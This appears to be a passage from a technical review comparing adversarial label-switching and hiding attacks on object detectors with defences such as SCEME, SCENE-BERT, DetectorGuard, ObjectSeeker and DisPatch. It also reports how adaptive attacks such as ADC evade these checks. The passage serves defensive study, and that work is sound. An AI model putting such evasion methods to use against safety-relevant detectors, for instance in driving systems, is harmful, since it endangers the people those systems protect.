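Li, Zhu and colleagues designed SCEME for Faster R-CNN in *Connecting the Dots* (2020). It works inside the detector, on the regions that the proposal stage passes to the second stage.

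1. SCEME takes the features that Faster R-CNN extracted from each region and links the region to every other region and to the picture as a whole.
2. A small network updates each region's features with information from the others. Sets of numbers called gates control how much the region keeps of its original features and how much it takes from the rest of the picture.
3. SCEME combines the region's original features and its gate values into a context profile.
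4. It passes the profile to an auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Each class has its own auto-encoder, trained on profiles from clean pictures, and SCEME uses the one for the label that the detector reported.
5. If the rebuilt profile differs from the original by more than a threshold, SCEME flags the region.

Suppose the detector labels a stop sign as an umbrella. The "umbrella" auto-encoder then receives the profile of a stop sign at a junction. It learned to rebuild the profiles of umbrellas, so it rebuilds this one with a large error.

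SCEME can also catch hiding because it treats background as another label to test, with its own auto-encoder. If an attack makes the second stage classify a stop sign as background, the sign's region is still among the proposals. SCEME sends that region's profile to the background auto-encoder, which learned from regions without objects and so should rebuild the sign's profile badly.

SCEME can check a hidden object only if the detector's proposal stage still proposes its region. Li and colleagues did not consider attacks on that stage because, they wrote, none existed. In their tests, more than 99% of hidden objects still had a proposal. But the older attack RAP and Li and Shafto's hiding loss for Faster R-CNN both target that stage. If such an attack removes every proposal over a stop sign, SCEME has no region to check.

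### How SCENE-BERT checks the list

Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, designed a check called SCENE-BERT that needs only the detector's final list of detections, so it works with YOLO as well as Faster R-CNN. It divides the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and turns each detection into a "word" made of its label and grid cell, such as "stop sign, top right", so that the whole list becomes a sentence. COCO has 80 classes, which with nine cells gives a vocabulary of 720 words.

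SCENE-BERT uses a version of BERT, a language model that learns by predicting masked words from the other words in a sentence. Yin and colleagues trained it this way on sentences made from the correct labels in each dataset.

To check a new picture, SCENE-BERT masks one detection at a time and calculates how confidently the remaining detections predict it. The picture's consistency score is the lowest of these values:

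score = min over i of f(word i, given all the other words),

where f is the model's confidence, or 0 if the word isn't among its predictions. SCENE-BERT flags the picture if the score is below a threshold.

The table gives an example with invented values for a picture of a car, a traffic light and a stop sign.

| Detector's list | Car | Traffic light | Third object | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
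| Clean, with "stop sign" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Sign relabelled as "umbrella" | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sign hidden | 0.5 | 0.3 | none | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0.1, SCENE-BERT would flag the label switch but not the hiding attack, which leaves the score exactly where it was.

### Why a missing object is harder to flag

SCENE-BERT can test the false "umbrella" directly because the umbrella is in the list. A hidden sign has no entry to test, so SCENE-BERT can detect its absence only through objects that depend on it. Yin and colleagues give the example of a watch, which should be on a person or a table. If an attack hides the person and the detector reports no table, the watch looks out of place. But the remaining people still fit the scene when an attack hides one person in a group.

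Even when SCENE-BERT detects a hiding attack, the object with the lowest score is one that is really there, such as the watch, so the check can signal an attack without identifying what is missing. With a label switch, the false label itself will often have the lowest score.

A check that flagged missing objects directly would also raise many false alarms. Suppose that, of 1,000 ordinary pictures of junctions, 400 contain a stop sign and 20 contain an umbrella. Flagging every junction with an umbrella would raise 20 false alarms, while flagging every junction without a stop sign would raise 600. Most objects are absent from most pictures, so an absence is suspicious only if the rest of the scene makes the object's presence nearly certain.

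The check in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* can catch some changed labels but can't catch hiding. It records which pairs of labels occur together in the training pictures, then accepts a new list of labels if every pair in it is on record. If an attack removes an object from an accepted list, the remaining pairs are all on record, so the check accepts the shorter list too. A wrong label creates new pairs, and the check rejects the list if any of them is not on record.

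Li and colleagues encountered the same limit when they compared SCEME with an older method based on co-occurrence. They could use that method against label switching but not against hiding, because it has no co-occurrence statistics for background.

Hiding an object can even make a picture look more normal. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, SCENE-BERT wrongly flagged a clean picture of a person, a cow and a boat, because cows and boats rarely or never appeared together in its training data. If an attacker had hidden the boat, SCENE-BERT would probably not have flagged the picture.

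### How well each check catches each attack

Both teams report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC-AUC. A check gives each input, either a picture or a region, a suspicion score and flags the inputs that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean inputs. The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of clean inputs flagged at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5, and a perfect check gives 1.

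The table shows ROC-AUC for attacks that change pixels digitally.

| Check | Dataset | Detector | Label switch | Hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCENE-BERT | PASCAL VOC | Faster R-CNN | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| SCENE-BERT | PASCAL VOC | YOLO | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| SCENE-BERT | COCO | Faster R-CNN | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| SCENE-BERT | COCO | YOLO | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| SCEME | PASCAL VOC | Faster R-CNN | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| SCEME | COCO | Faster R-CNN | 0.96 | 0.98 |

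SCENE-BERT is much better at catching label switching than hiding, and the choice of detector hardly matters. It is barely better than guessing at catching hiding on COCO. Yin and colleagues explain that COCO pictures contain more objects, so hiding one usually has little effect on how consistent the scene looks. COCO pictures average 7.7 objects but only 3.5 classes, so hiding an object will often leave another of the same class in the scene.

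SCENE-BERT's better result for hiding on PASCAL VOC may come from short object lists, which would make the result less useful. Yin and colleagues left out pictures with a single object because these offer no context. But if an attack hides one of two objects, the list shrinks to a single word, with no other words to predict it from. Such a list could get a low score just because it is short, and short lists are common in PASCAL VOC. Yin and colleagues did not break down their results by number of objects, which would have tested this.

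Li and colleagues did report SCEME's results by number of objects, again for digital attacks.

| Objects in picture | VOC, label switch | VOC, hiding | COCO, label switch | COCO, hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.927 | 0.994 | 0.976 | 0.991 |
| 2 | 0.901 | 0.986 | 0.964 | 0.987 |
| 3 | 0.888 | 0.960 | 0.922 | 0.972 |
| 4 | 0.889 | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.890 | 0.958 | 0.952 | 0.963 |
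| 6 | 0.912 | too few | 0.965 | 0.983 |

SCEME doesn't share SCENE-BERT's weakness. Its score for hiding on COCO never falls below 0.938 and is higher than its score for label switching in every row of the table. Both scores dip at four objects and then recover. Li and colleagues suggest that adding a few objects makes each one smaller, so fewer regions cover it, and that relationships between objects make up for this only when there are more objects. The table stops at six objects, below the COCO average, but the overall score of 0.98 for hiding suggests that SCEME also works well on busier pictures.

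SCEME did not always catch hiding more easily than label switching. Li and colleagues also simulated printed stickers by adding them to the pictures digitally. For these, SCEME scored 0.976 for hiding and 0.973 for label switching on PASCAL VOC, but 0.968 for hiding and 0.989 for label switching on COCO.

SCEME's scores are for regions and SCENE-BERT's are for whole pictures, so they are not strictly comparable. Yin and colleagues adapted SCEME to whole pictures by giving each picture the highest error of any of its regions. On PASCAL VOC, SCEME then scored 0.93 for label switching and 0.95 for hiding, still well ahead of SCENE-BERT. They did not run it on COCO, where many classes have too few examples to train an auto-encoder. Li and colleagues had trained auto-encoders for only 11 of COCO's 80 classes, plus background, so their COCO results for label switching cover only those 11 target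 labels.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, later tested SCEME on whole pictures from both collections, using the same 11 classes for COCO. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged one clean picture in ten. Among ordinary attacks that had fooled the detector, SCEME caught 88% of label switches and 89% of hiding attacks on COCO, and 80% and 70% on PASCAL VOC. At this threshold, SCEME missed hiding attacks more often than label switches on PASCAL VOC, although its ROC-AUC there is higher for hiding. The two results can differ because ROC-AUC averages over all thresholds. The attacks also differed, since Li and colleagues confined the digital changes to the object's box, while the ADC tests allowed changes anywhere in the picture.

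### Whether SCEME really uses the scene

SCEME may catch hidden objects mostly by examining the regions they occupy rather than the rest of the scene. Li and colleagues tested a version without the gates that carry information from other regions, so its auto-encoders received only each region's own features. The table compares this version with the full one on digital attacks.

| Attack and dataset | Region's own features | With gates added |
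|---|---|---|
| Label switch, PASCAL VOC | 0.866 | 0.938 |
| Label switch, COCO | 0.901 | 0.959 |
| Hiding, PASCAL VOC | 0.976 | 0.981 |
| Hiding, COCO | 0.976 | 0.984 |

Adding the gates raised scores by 0.06 to 0.07 for label switching and by less than 0.01 for hiding. Hiding had less room to improve, but the gates also closed a smaller share of its gap to a perfect score (a third or less, compared with more than half for label switching).

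The scene helps SCEME more against label switching than against hiding, which agrees with SCENE-BERT's results. SCEME catches hiding well because even a check that ignores the other regions can distinguish a region containing a stop sign from background. However, each region's own features already include some information about its surroundings, because the detector's later layers combine information from a large part of the picture.

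SCEME also checks whether overlapping region proposals agree. If several proposals cover one object, an attack may change the label of only some of them, or disturb their features in inconsistent ways. On PASCAL VOC, the score for detecting label switching rose from 0.830 for objects with one to three proposals to 0.950 for those with nine to twelve. The score for detecting hiding was at least 0.977 regardless of the number of proposals. A label switch may therefore be more likely to escape this check if its target is a small or distant sign that gets only a few proposals.

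Checks that ignore the scene show no consistent difference between the attacks. Both teams also tested feature squeezing, which compares the detector's output for a picture with its output for a simplified copy with fewer colours and smoother detail. On Faster R-CNN and COCO, Yin and colleagues measured 0.60 for label switching and 0.74 for hiding, so feature squeezing was much better than SCENE-BERT at catching hiding there. On YOLO and COCO, the order reversed, with 0.66 for label switching and 0.60 for hiding. SCENE-BERT therefore struggles with hiding because it relies on the list, rather than because hidden objects are inherently hard for a program to detect.

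### False alarms

An attack detector with a high ROC-AUC can still raise too many false alarms for everyday use. Li and colleagues tested SCEME on 1,000 attacked stop signs from COCO that Faster R-CNN had misclassified, and measured how many it caught at different false-alarm rates.

| Clean regions wrongly flagged | Stop signs caught, own features only | Stop signs caught, full SCEME |
|---|---|---|
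| 0.1% | 33% | 54% |
| 1% | 64% | 74% |
| 10% | 91% | 93% |

The scene helped most when few false alarms were acceptable. But even with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per region, SCEME would wrongly flag about 10% of clean pictures if it checked 100 regions in each and its errors were independent. Errors on overlapping regions are probably not independent, so the real share could be lower. A car's camera takes many pictures per second, so a usable system would need an even lower rate or would have to wait for several suspicious frames in a row.

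A label switch can also cause a false alarm about another object. In one picture, an attack changed the label of a horse, and SCEME also flagged the person beside it because the false label had changed the person's context. Li and colleagues report that this was rare. A system that discarded flagged detections could remove a correctly detected person along with the mislabeled horse.

### Wrong labels that fit the scene

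An attacker can avoid a clash by choosing a plausible label. Yin and colleagues show cases where SCENE-BERT missed an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. In one, the attack relabelled a person as a horse, leaving a person and a horse in the list. In another, it relabelled a keyboard next to a laptop as another laptop. SCENE-BERT also tends to miss a bus relabelled as a car.

Yin and colleagues reply that having to fit the scene restricts the attacker, and that plausible errors do less harm. A car that mistakes a bus for another car will probably still avoid it, and they argue that mistaking a stop sign for a yield sign may not cause an accident. This is reasonable when the true and false labels call for similar behaviour, but a plausible false label can call for different behaviour. People and dogs often appear together, so "dog" could be a plausible label for a pedestrian, and a driving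 program might respond to the two differently.

PASCAL VOC has no class for any traffic sign, and COCO has only "stop sign", so neither dataset can test a switch from one kind of sign to another or show which attack is easier to spot on signs. Li and colleagues point out that zebra crossings are common near stop signs and unusual near speed-limit signs. A check trained on detailed road scenes could use this difference, but one limited to COCO's labels could not, because COCO has no class for zebra crossings.

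If no plausible label suits the attacker's purpose, the attacker can change other labels too, much as CAA does with its helper objects. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* tested this against its pair-based check. An attack succeeded only if the object received the target label and the whole list passed the check. On Faster R-CNN, with full access and a limit of 30 brightness levels, attacks that relabelled all the objects at random succeeded on 35% of 500 PASCAL VOC pictures, compared with 92% for attacks that chose labels recorded together with the target.

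That comparison makes the check look stronger than it was. Relabelling every object at random creates many new pairs, and the check rejects the list if even one pair is unrecorded. The same paper also tested a simpler attack that relabelled only the chosen object. This attack succeeded on 66% of pictures, so the check missed it at least that often.

The pair-based check can miss changed labels partly because it accepts any pair that occurred even once in the training pictures. Requiring more occurrences would make it stricter, but it would also reject more clean pictures with unusual combinations. The check also ignores size and position, so an umbrella as large as a bus would pass if the labels were compatible. The paper assumes that the attacker and the defender use the same record of pairs. If the defender used a different record, some of the attacker's combinations would presumably fail.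 The paper didn't test hiding, which would have passed this check without any adjustment.

### When the attacker plans for SCEME

ADC is an attack designed to fool Faster R-CNN and SCEME together by finding a change to the picture that gives the attacker's chosen result and keeps SCEME's errors low. Yin and colleagues compared it with an ordinary attack that ignores SCEME. For label switching, they used random target labels. In the table, "fooled" is the percentage of attempts that fooled the detector, and "escaped" is the percentage of those that SCEME then failed to flag.

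| Dataset and goal | Ordinary, fooled | Ordinary, escaped | ADC, fooled | ADC, escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, label switch | 97.0 | 19.9 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| PASCAL VOC, hiding | 98.6 | 30.1 | 98.6 | 87.2 |
| COCO, label switch | 93.1 | 11.9 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| COCO, hiding | 97.3 | 11.2 | 90.8 | 75.5 |

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that fooled the detector and also escaped SCEME. On PASCAL VOC, ADC raised this share from 19% to 80% for label switching and from 30% to 86% for hiding. On COCO, it rose from 11% to 73% for label switching and from 11% to 69% for hiding. With ADC, hiding did better by 6 points on PASCAL VOC and label switching did better by 4 points on COCO, so neither attack is clearly easier to spot when the attacker knows the check.

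Keeping SCEME's internal values secret gave little protection. Yin and colleagues computed the attack on a substitute detector and check, trained on different pictures from PASCAL VOC. When used against the real system, 81% of label switches and 74% of hiding attacks fooled both the detector and the check. The substitute had the same design and classes as the real system, so a system whose design the attacker doesn't know might do better.

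Label switching depended more than hiding on the attacker's ability to alter the rest of the picture. When Yin and colleagues allowed changes only inside the object's box, the share of attempts that succeeded at both tasks on PASCAL VOC fell from 80% to 59% for label switching, but only from 86% to 79% for hiding. They conclude that an attacker who switches a label has to adjust the surroundings to avoid a clash, while hiding an object generally causes no clash.

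The separate rates suggest another explanation: confining changes to the box mainly made the detector harder to fool. Label switching's success rate against the detector fell from 89% to 67%, but the share of successful attacks that then escaped SCEME hardly changed, from 91% to 89%. Perhaps the attacker had too few pixels to change, or the detector uses the surroundings to recognise objects. The COCO results look similar, but the fooling rate for hiding is exactly 90.82% under three different conditions, which may be a copying error.

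In two of Yin and colleagues' pictures, switching one object's label also added false objects elsewhere in the scene. When ADC made the detector label a car as a TV monitor, the detector also reported part of the car park as a table. When ADC relabelled another car as a bicycle, the detector also reported a nonexistent person on top of it. These additions make the false label more plausible, but they also add boxes, which a check on the number of boxes might detect. On COCO, the attacks tended to succeed less often in pictures with more objects. Yin and colleagues suspect that changing one object is harder when it must stay consistent with many others.

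ADC was not tested against SCENE-BERT. An attacker hiding an object would hardly need a special method to evade a COCO-trained SCENE-BERT, which was already close to guessing at whether an object had been hidden.

### Checks based on vision-language models

Vision-language models process pictures and text together, so they can answer questions about a scene or judge how well a description fits it. In principle, such a model could help detect both attacks. A checking program could use it to judge whether an umbrella belongs at a junction. The program could also use it to check whether the picture contains a stop sign, then compare the answer with the detector's list. A hidden sign would then show up as a mismatch between the two, even if nothing else in the list looked wrong.

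*Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (2026) addresses a problem close to label switching, which is how to tell whether a subject that looks normal in itself fits its surroundings. It reports that CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text, does not clearly separate fitting from unfitting cases, and that a version trained for the task separates them better. The method detects unusual scenes rather than attacks, so it could also flag a real boat beside a cow.

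A model used to spot hiding attacks may report what usually belongs in a scene instead of what is there. *ORIC* (2025) tests vision-language models on objects that don't fit their surroundings and on absent objects that would fit. The models were significantly worse at recognising that an object was absent when it suited the scene. A model with this bias might report a stop sign at a junction that has none and raise a false alarm about a hidden sign.

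Attackers can also target a vision-language model used as the checker. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) shows an altered picture that makes such a model describe a military tank as an ambulance. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026) presents the equivalent of a hiding attack, which is meant to conceal an object from the model while keeping the model's description of the rest of the scene consistent.

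Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, propose a way to detect attacks on the vision-language model itself. They measure how strongly a picture matches a range of general descriptions and how stable these matches are when the picture changes slightly. A small separate model then uses these measurements to judge whether someone has tampered with the picture. It kept much of its accuracy on kinds of attack absent from its training data. A system that uses a vision-language model to check an object detector could add this test to protect the checker, but the test doesn't check the detector's list of objects.

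## What do patch defences guarantee against each attack?

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a stated size, whatever its pattern, can cause a stated error on a given object. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) proves only that an object can't disappear unnoticed, and its proof does not cover changes to the object's label. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) proves that a box with the right label stays in the output, but a false label can still appear beside it.

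Both teams measure certified recall, the share of all real objects in a test set for which the proof holds. To compute it, they need to know each object's true box and choose the patch's size and possible positions. A driver can't use certified recall to check whether the sign ahead is protected, because the true boxes aren't known on the road.

### Objectness that a patch cannot erase

DetectorGuard runs a second network beside an ordinary detector. Each of this network's features depends on a region of only 33 by 33 pixels, so a small patch can corrupt only a few of them. In the main tests, a 32-by-32-pixel patch on a 416-by-416 picture can affect at most 64 of the 2,304 features. In ResNet-50, a common backbone, each feature can by contrast depend on a region larger than the whole picture.

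The second network scores many overlapping windows for each class. It raises negative evidence to zero before adding up the scores, so a patch can remove the evidence for an object from the features it reaches but can't cancel evidence from the rest of the object. DetectorGuard then keeps only the highest object score at each location, discards the class, and converts the scores into a yes-or-no map of where objects are.

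Finally, DetectorGuard compares the map with the ordinary detector's boxes. A box accounts for any "yes" region under it, whatever the box's label. If a large enough cluster of "yes" locations has no box over it, DetectorGuard raises an alert and gives no detections. If the ordinary detector reports a box where the map is empty, DetectorGuard keeps the box, so the second network's misses don't change the output on clean pictures.

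To certify an object, Xiang and Mittal go through every allowed patch position, set the evidence from all the affected features to zero, and check that a cluster remains inside the object's box. If one always does, any attempt to hide the object with an allowed patch either leaves a box over part of it or triggers the alert.

With YOLOv4 as the ordinary detector, this worked for 24.6% of PASCAL VOC objects when the patch was far from the object and 7.5% when it was on the object. On COCO, the figures were 10.1% and 1.9%. Replacing YOLOv4 with a hypothetical detector that makes no mistakes on clean pictures raised the PASCAL VOC figures only to 28.6% and 8.3%, so the second network is the main limit. DetectorGuard raised false alerts on 4.0% of clean PASCAL VOC pictures and 1.6% of clean COCO pictures.

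### Half-pictures without the patch

ObjectSeeker runs an ordinary detector on masked copies of the picture and needs no second network. It divides the picture with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines and masks each side of each line in turn, which gives 120 masked copies. Wherever a single patch is, some masks cover it completely, so the attacker can't influence the detector's output on those copies.

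The masked pictures produce many duplicate boxes, so ObjectSeeker compares them with the boxes from the unmasked picture. It deletes a masked-picture box if an unmasked-picture box with the same label covers more than 60% of it. It then merges similar boxes among the rest and adds the merged boxes to the detections from the unmasked picture.

The attacker may control every box from the unmasked picture and could try to use one to delete a good box. Suppose a stop sign measures 100 by 100 pixels and a patch covers part of its right side. With that side masked, the detector draws a "stop sign" box around the left 60 columns. To delete this box, the attacker needs another "stop sign" box that covers more than 60% of it, which is more than 3,600 of the sign's 10,000 pixels. Either way, the output contains a "stop sign" box over more than 36% of the sign. In general, if m is the masked-picture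 box and g is the true box, the share of the object that is sure to have a correctly labelled box over it is more than

(0.6 × area of m − area of m outside g) ÷ area of g.

An object is certified if, for every allowed patch position, at least one mask that covers the patch gives a box for which this value is above zero.

Xiang and colleagues also tested a version that ignores labels when comparing boxes, and reran DetectorGuard under the same conditions. The table shows certified recall in percent for the one-stage detector YOLOR and a square patch covering 1% of the picture.

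| Defence and guarantee | VOC, patch far away | VOC, patch on object | COCO, patch far away | COCO, patch on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard, presence | 32.7 | 12.0 | 13.7 | 3.0 |
| ObjectSeeker, presence | 61.9 | 21.5 | 44.6 | 18.1 |
| ObjectSeeker, presence and label | 58.9 | 18.0 | 41.5 | 15.5 |

Requiring the right label lowers the share of objects ObjectSeeker can certify by about three percentage points, wherever the patch is. This is a small fraction of the objects certified against distant patches, but about a sixth of those certified against patches on the object. Xiang and colleagues point out that a detector shown only part of an object can confuse similar classes, such as a motorbike and a bicycle. It still detects something there, which is enough for the weaker guarantee that doesn't require the right label.

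The figures for patches on the object are low partly because the patch can completely cover some objects in the test pictures. About 10% of PASCAL VOC objects and 47% of COCO objects are smaller than the patch.

The guarantee also requires only that the box overlap the object at all, so a certified sign could still count as hidden under the usual test, which requires an IoU of at least 0.5. Xiang and colleagues designed another version that certifies an IoU above 0.5, but only against patches far from the object. With YOLOR, this version certified 48.3% of PASCAL VOC objects and 37.8% of COCO objects.

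### A stop sign that becomes an umbrella

Suppose a patch on a stop sign makes the ordinary detector label the sign "umbrella" while the box stays in place. Suppose also that each defence has certified this sign, and that the detector still recognises it when a mask covers the patch. The table compares this attack with a patch that makes the detector miss the sign.

| Attack | No defence | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker |
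|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | nothing | alert | stop sign |
| Label switch | umbrella | umbrella | umbrella and stop sign |

DetectorGuard outputs the false label without raising an alert. Its second network finds an object at the sign's position, but the detector's "umbrella" box already covers that object. The proof still holds, because it guarantees only a box or an alert.

ObjectSeeker treats boxes with different labels as if they didn't overlap, so the "umbrella" box can't delete the "stop sign" boxes from the masked pictures. The version that ignores labels would delete them and report only an umbrella.

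Although Xiang and colleagues present ObjectSeeker as a defence against hiding, their proof covers every pattern the patch could carry, including one designed to switch the label. At least one box overlapping a certified object will therefore always have the source label. But ObjectSeeker also keeps all the boxes from the unmasked picture, including the one with the false label. The attack would still count as a success under Chow and colleagues' test for label switching, which only requires that an overlapping box have the target label.

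A driving program that brakes for any reported stop sign would still brake, but one that keeps only the highest-confidence label at each position might keep "umbrella".

### Why a label is harder to prove

To prove that an object is present, a defence needs only a lower limit on the evidence for it. If a patch can remove at most 30 of the 90 units of evidence for a stop sign, at least 60 remain, and the object is certified if the threshold is below 60. To prove that "stop sign" is the detector's best label, the defence also needs an upper limit on the evidence for every other class. If "stop sign" may be left with only 60 units, the patch must be unable to raise "umbrella", or any other class, to 60.

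DetectorGuard stops the evidence from falling below zero but sets no upper limit on it, so a patch could give "umbrella" an arbitrarily high score. This doesn't weaken the proof that an object is present, because extra evidence for a false class only makes the location look more like an object.

ObjectSeeker reports both labels instead of choosing between them. Xiang and colleagues show that a defence could meet this kind of guarantee by responding to every suspected attack with boxes of all classes around the whole picture, because one of those boxes would have the right label. ObjectSeeker doesn't do this, and its accuracy on clean pictures is within about 1.5 points of the undefended detectors'. But a guarantee that the right label is among those reported is much weaker than a guarantee that it is the only label on the object.

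Xiang and Mittal deal with hiding first because a detector can't classify an object it hasn't found, and because a car that mistakes another car for a pedestrian will still stop. They accept that the second reason fails for traffic signs, where the label matters most, and suggest passing each box to a separate classifier built to resist patches. They call a similar extension for false boxes a strong empirical defence but don't claim a proof for it. A proof would probably have to cover every box the attacker could cause, since the attacker can shift the box and change which part of the picture the classifier receives.

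Classifiers with proven guarantees against patches have continued to improve. *MRCert* (2026) describes one that tries to recover the correct label from a patched picture and reports whether that label is certified. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead guarantee a warning for every harmful patched version of a certified picture. They extend the guarantee to pictures that the classifier gets wrong even without a patch. These classifiers don't find objects, but either kind could check the label on a detector's box.

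*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob and Xiang, 2025) comes closer to separating the two errors. It certifies classifiers that list every class in a picture, and treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Relabelling a picture's only stop sign as an umbrella would change the stop sign answer from yes to no and the umbrella answer from no to yes, while hiding the sign would change only the stop sign answer. But the classifier doesn't draw boxes, so it can't show which object changed. If a picture has two stop signs and an attacker hides one, the correct answer for stop signs is still yes.

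### Repainting the patch

Defences without proofs can remove a patch. *DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a diffusion model, the kind of image generator that ODPure uses against backdoors. It lays a 32 by 32 checkerboard over the picture, and the model repaints the white squares using the black ones as context, then the reverse. The two results combine into a fully repainted picture.

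DisPatch then measures how much each pixel changed. It uses the repainted version of the pixels that changed a lot and keeps the original version of the rest. Ma and colleagues expect most of a patch's pixels to change a lot, because the model learned from ordinary pictures and tends to replace a patch's unusual pattern with something more typical.

DisPatch was tested on YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and DETR against three attacks that hide people, using a printed-style patch, a more natural-looking patch and a clothing pattern. Averaged over all nine combinations, DisPatch raised mAP from 68.6% to 89.3%, while PAD, an earlier defence, reached 87.2%. PAD had higher recall averaged over several IoU thresholds, at 68.1% to DisPatch's 66.7%. Recall measures more directly whether people stay hidden, so DisPatch's higher mAP doesn't make it the better defence against hiding. However, DisPatch takes 0.32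 seconds per picture, while PAD takes more than a minute.

DisPatch also reduced the success of a printed patch that a person wore in front of a camera. In indoor tests against YOLOv3, the patch hid the person in 99% of frames without a defence and 20% with DisPatch. These rates count a person as hidden unless the detector's confidence is above 0.9, a high threshold that makes hiding easier.

Ma and colleagues tested DisPatch against creation attacks using 873 photographs of real printed patches. It reduced the success rate from 42.4% to 24.8% for patches meant to create any false object, and from 8.2% to 1.3% for patches meant to create an object of a chosen class. Even without a defence, choosing the class made the attack much less successful, as it often does in label switching.

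Ma and colleagues did not test label switching on real objects. Removing the patch should help against either attack, but recovering the correct label may require more accurate repainting than recovering a hidden object. If a patch covers the number on a speed-limit sign, the repainting model could paint a convincing sign with the wrong number. The detector would then find a sign, so the hiding attack would fail, but the label could still be wrong. The model does sometimes lose detail, and with a coarser checkerboard it visibly damaged the image of a person's head and feet.

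### An attacker who knows about the repainting

Ma and colleagues also tried attacks designed to get past DisPatch. They added a second term, weighted by α, to the attacker's loss to reward patches that change little when the model repaints them. The table shows YOLOv3's mAP in percent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| α | Printed-style patch, no defence | With DisPatch | Natural-looking patch, no defence | With DisPatch |
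|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.8 | 90.3 | 70.7 | 84.0 |
| 0.5 | 76.1 | 90.8 | 76.5 | 84.5 |
| 1 | 80.2 | 90.8 | 80.8 | 86.4 |
| 5 | 85.7 | 90.4 | 82.6 | 86.8 |

The extra term in the loss made the patches worse at hiding people and didn't help them defeat the defence. Ma and colleagues found that the two parts of the loss pushed the pixel values in conflicting directions at almost every step, so a patch that survived repainting no longer fooled the detector well.

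This is encouraging but limited evidence. The main part of the loss came from the original attack and didn't measure whether YOLOv3 still found the person after repainting. An attacker could instead compute the loss on the repainted picture, and so search directly for patches that defeat the whole system. The tests also covered only the hiding attack, on one detector. A certificate, by contrast, covers every patch within its limits, including any that researchers haven't thought of.

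The two kinds of result are not comparable. DisPatch's 89.3% was measured against three known attacks, while ObjectSeeker's 18.0% for patches on PASCAL VOC objects counts only the objects that no patch pattern at any allowed position could hide. The detector would probably still find many of the remaining objects under most real attacks.

### Several patches in one picture

ObjectSeeker's certificate assumes a single patch. When Ma and colleagues put a patch on every person, ObjectSeeker did worse than no defence. On Faster R-CNN, the printed-style patch reduced mAP to 51.0% without a defence and to 18.4% with ObjectSeeker. Across the six combinations of attack and detector on which they tested ObjectSeeker, average mAP was 70.4% without a defence and 49.7% with it.

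Ma and colleagues attribute this to the single-patch assumption. If there are patches on both sides of every dividing line, no half-picture is free of them, and the proof no longer applies. That explains why ObjectSeeker failed to help, but not why average recall over the six combinations fell from 65.5% without it to 38.1% with it. ObjectSeeker's output includes all the boxes from the unmasked picture, so with the same settings it should find at least as many people as the undefended detector. A stricter confidence threshold in the ObjectSeeker runs could be one reason for the drop, especially as recall also fell on clean pictures.

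ObjectSeeker can handle two patches if it masks two areas at once. Xiang and colleagues tried this on 200 PASCAL VOC pictures with two patches, each covering 0.5% of the picture. They certified 51.7% of objects when the patches were far from the object and 5.1% when they were on it, but checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions. Masking two areas also takes many more detector runs, because the method combines every mask with every other, so 40 masks give up to 820 different masked pictures.
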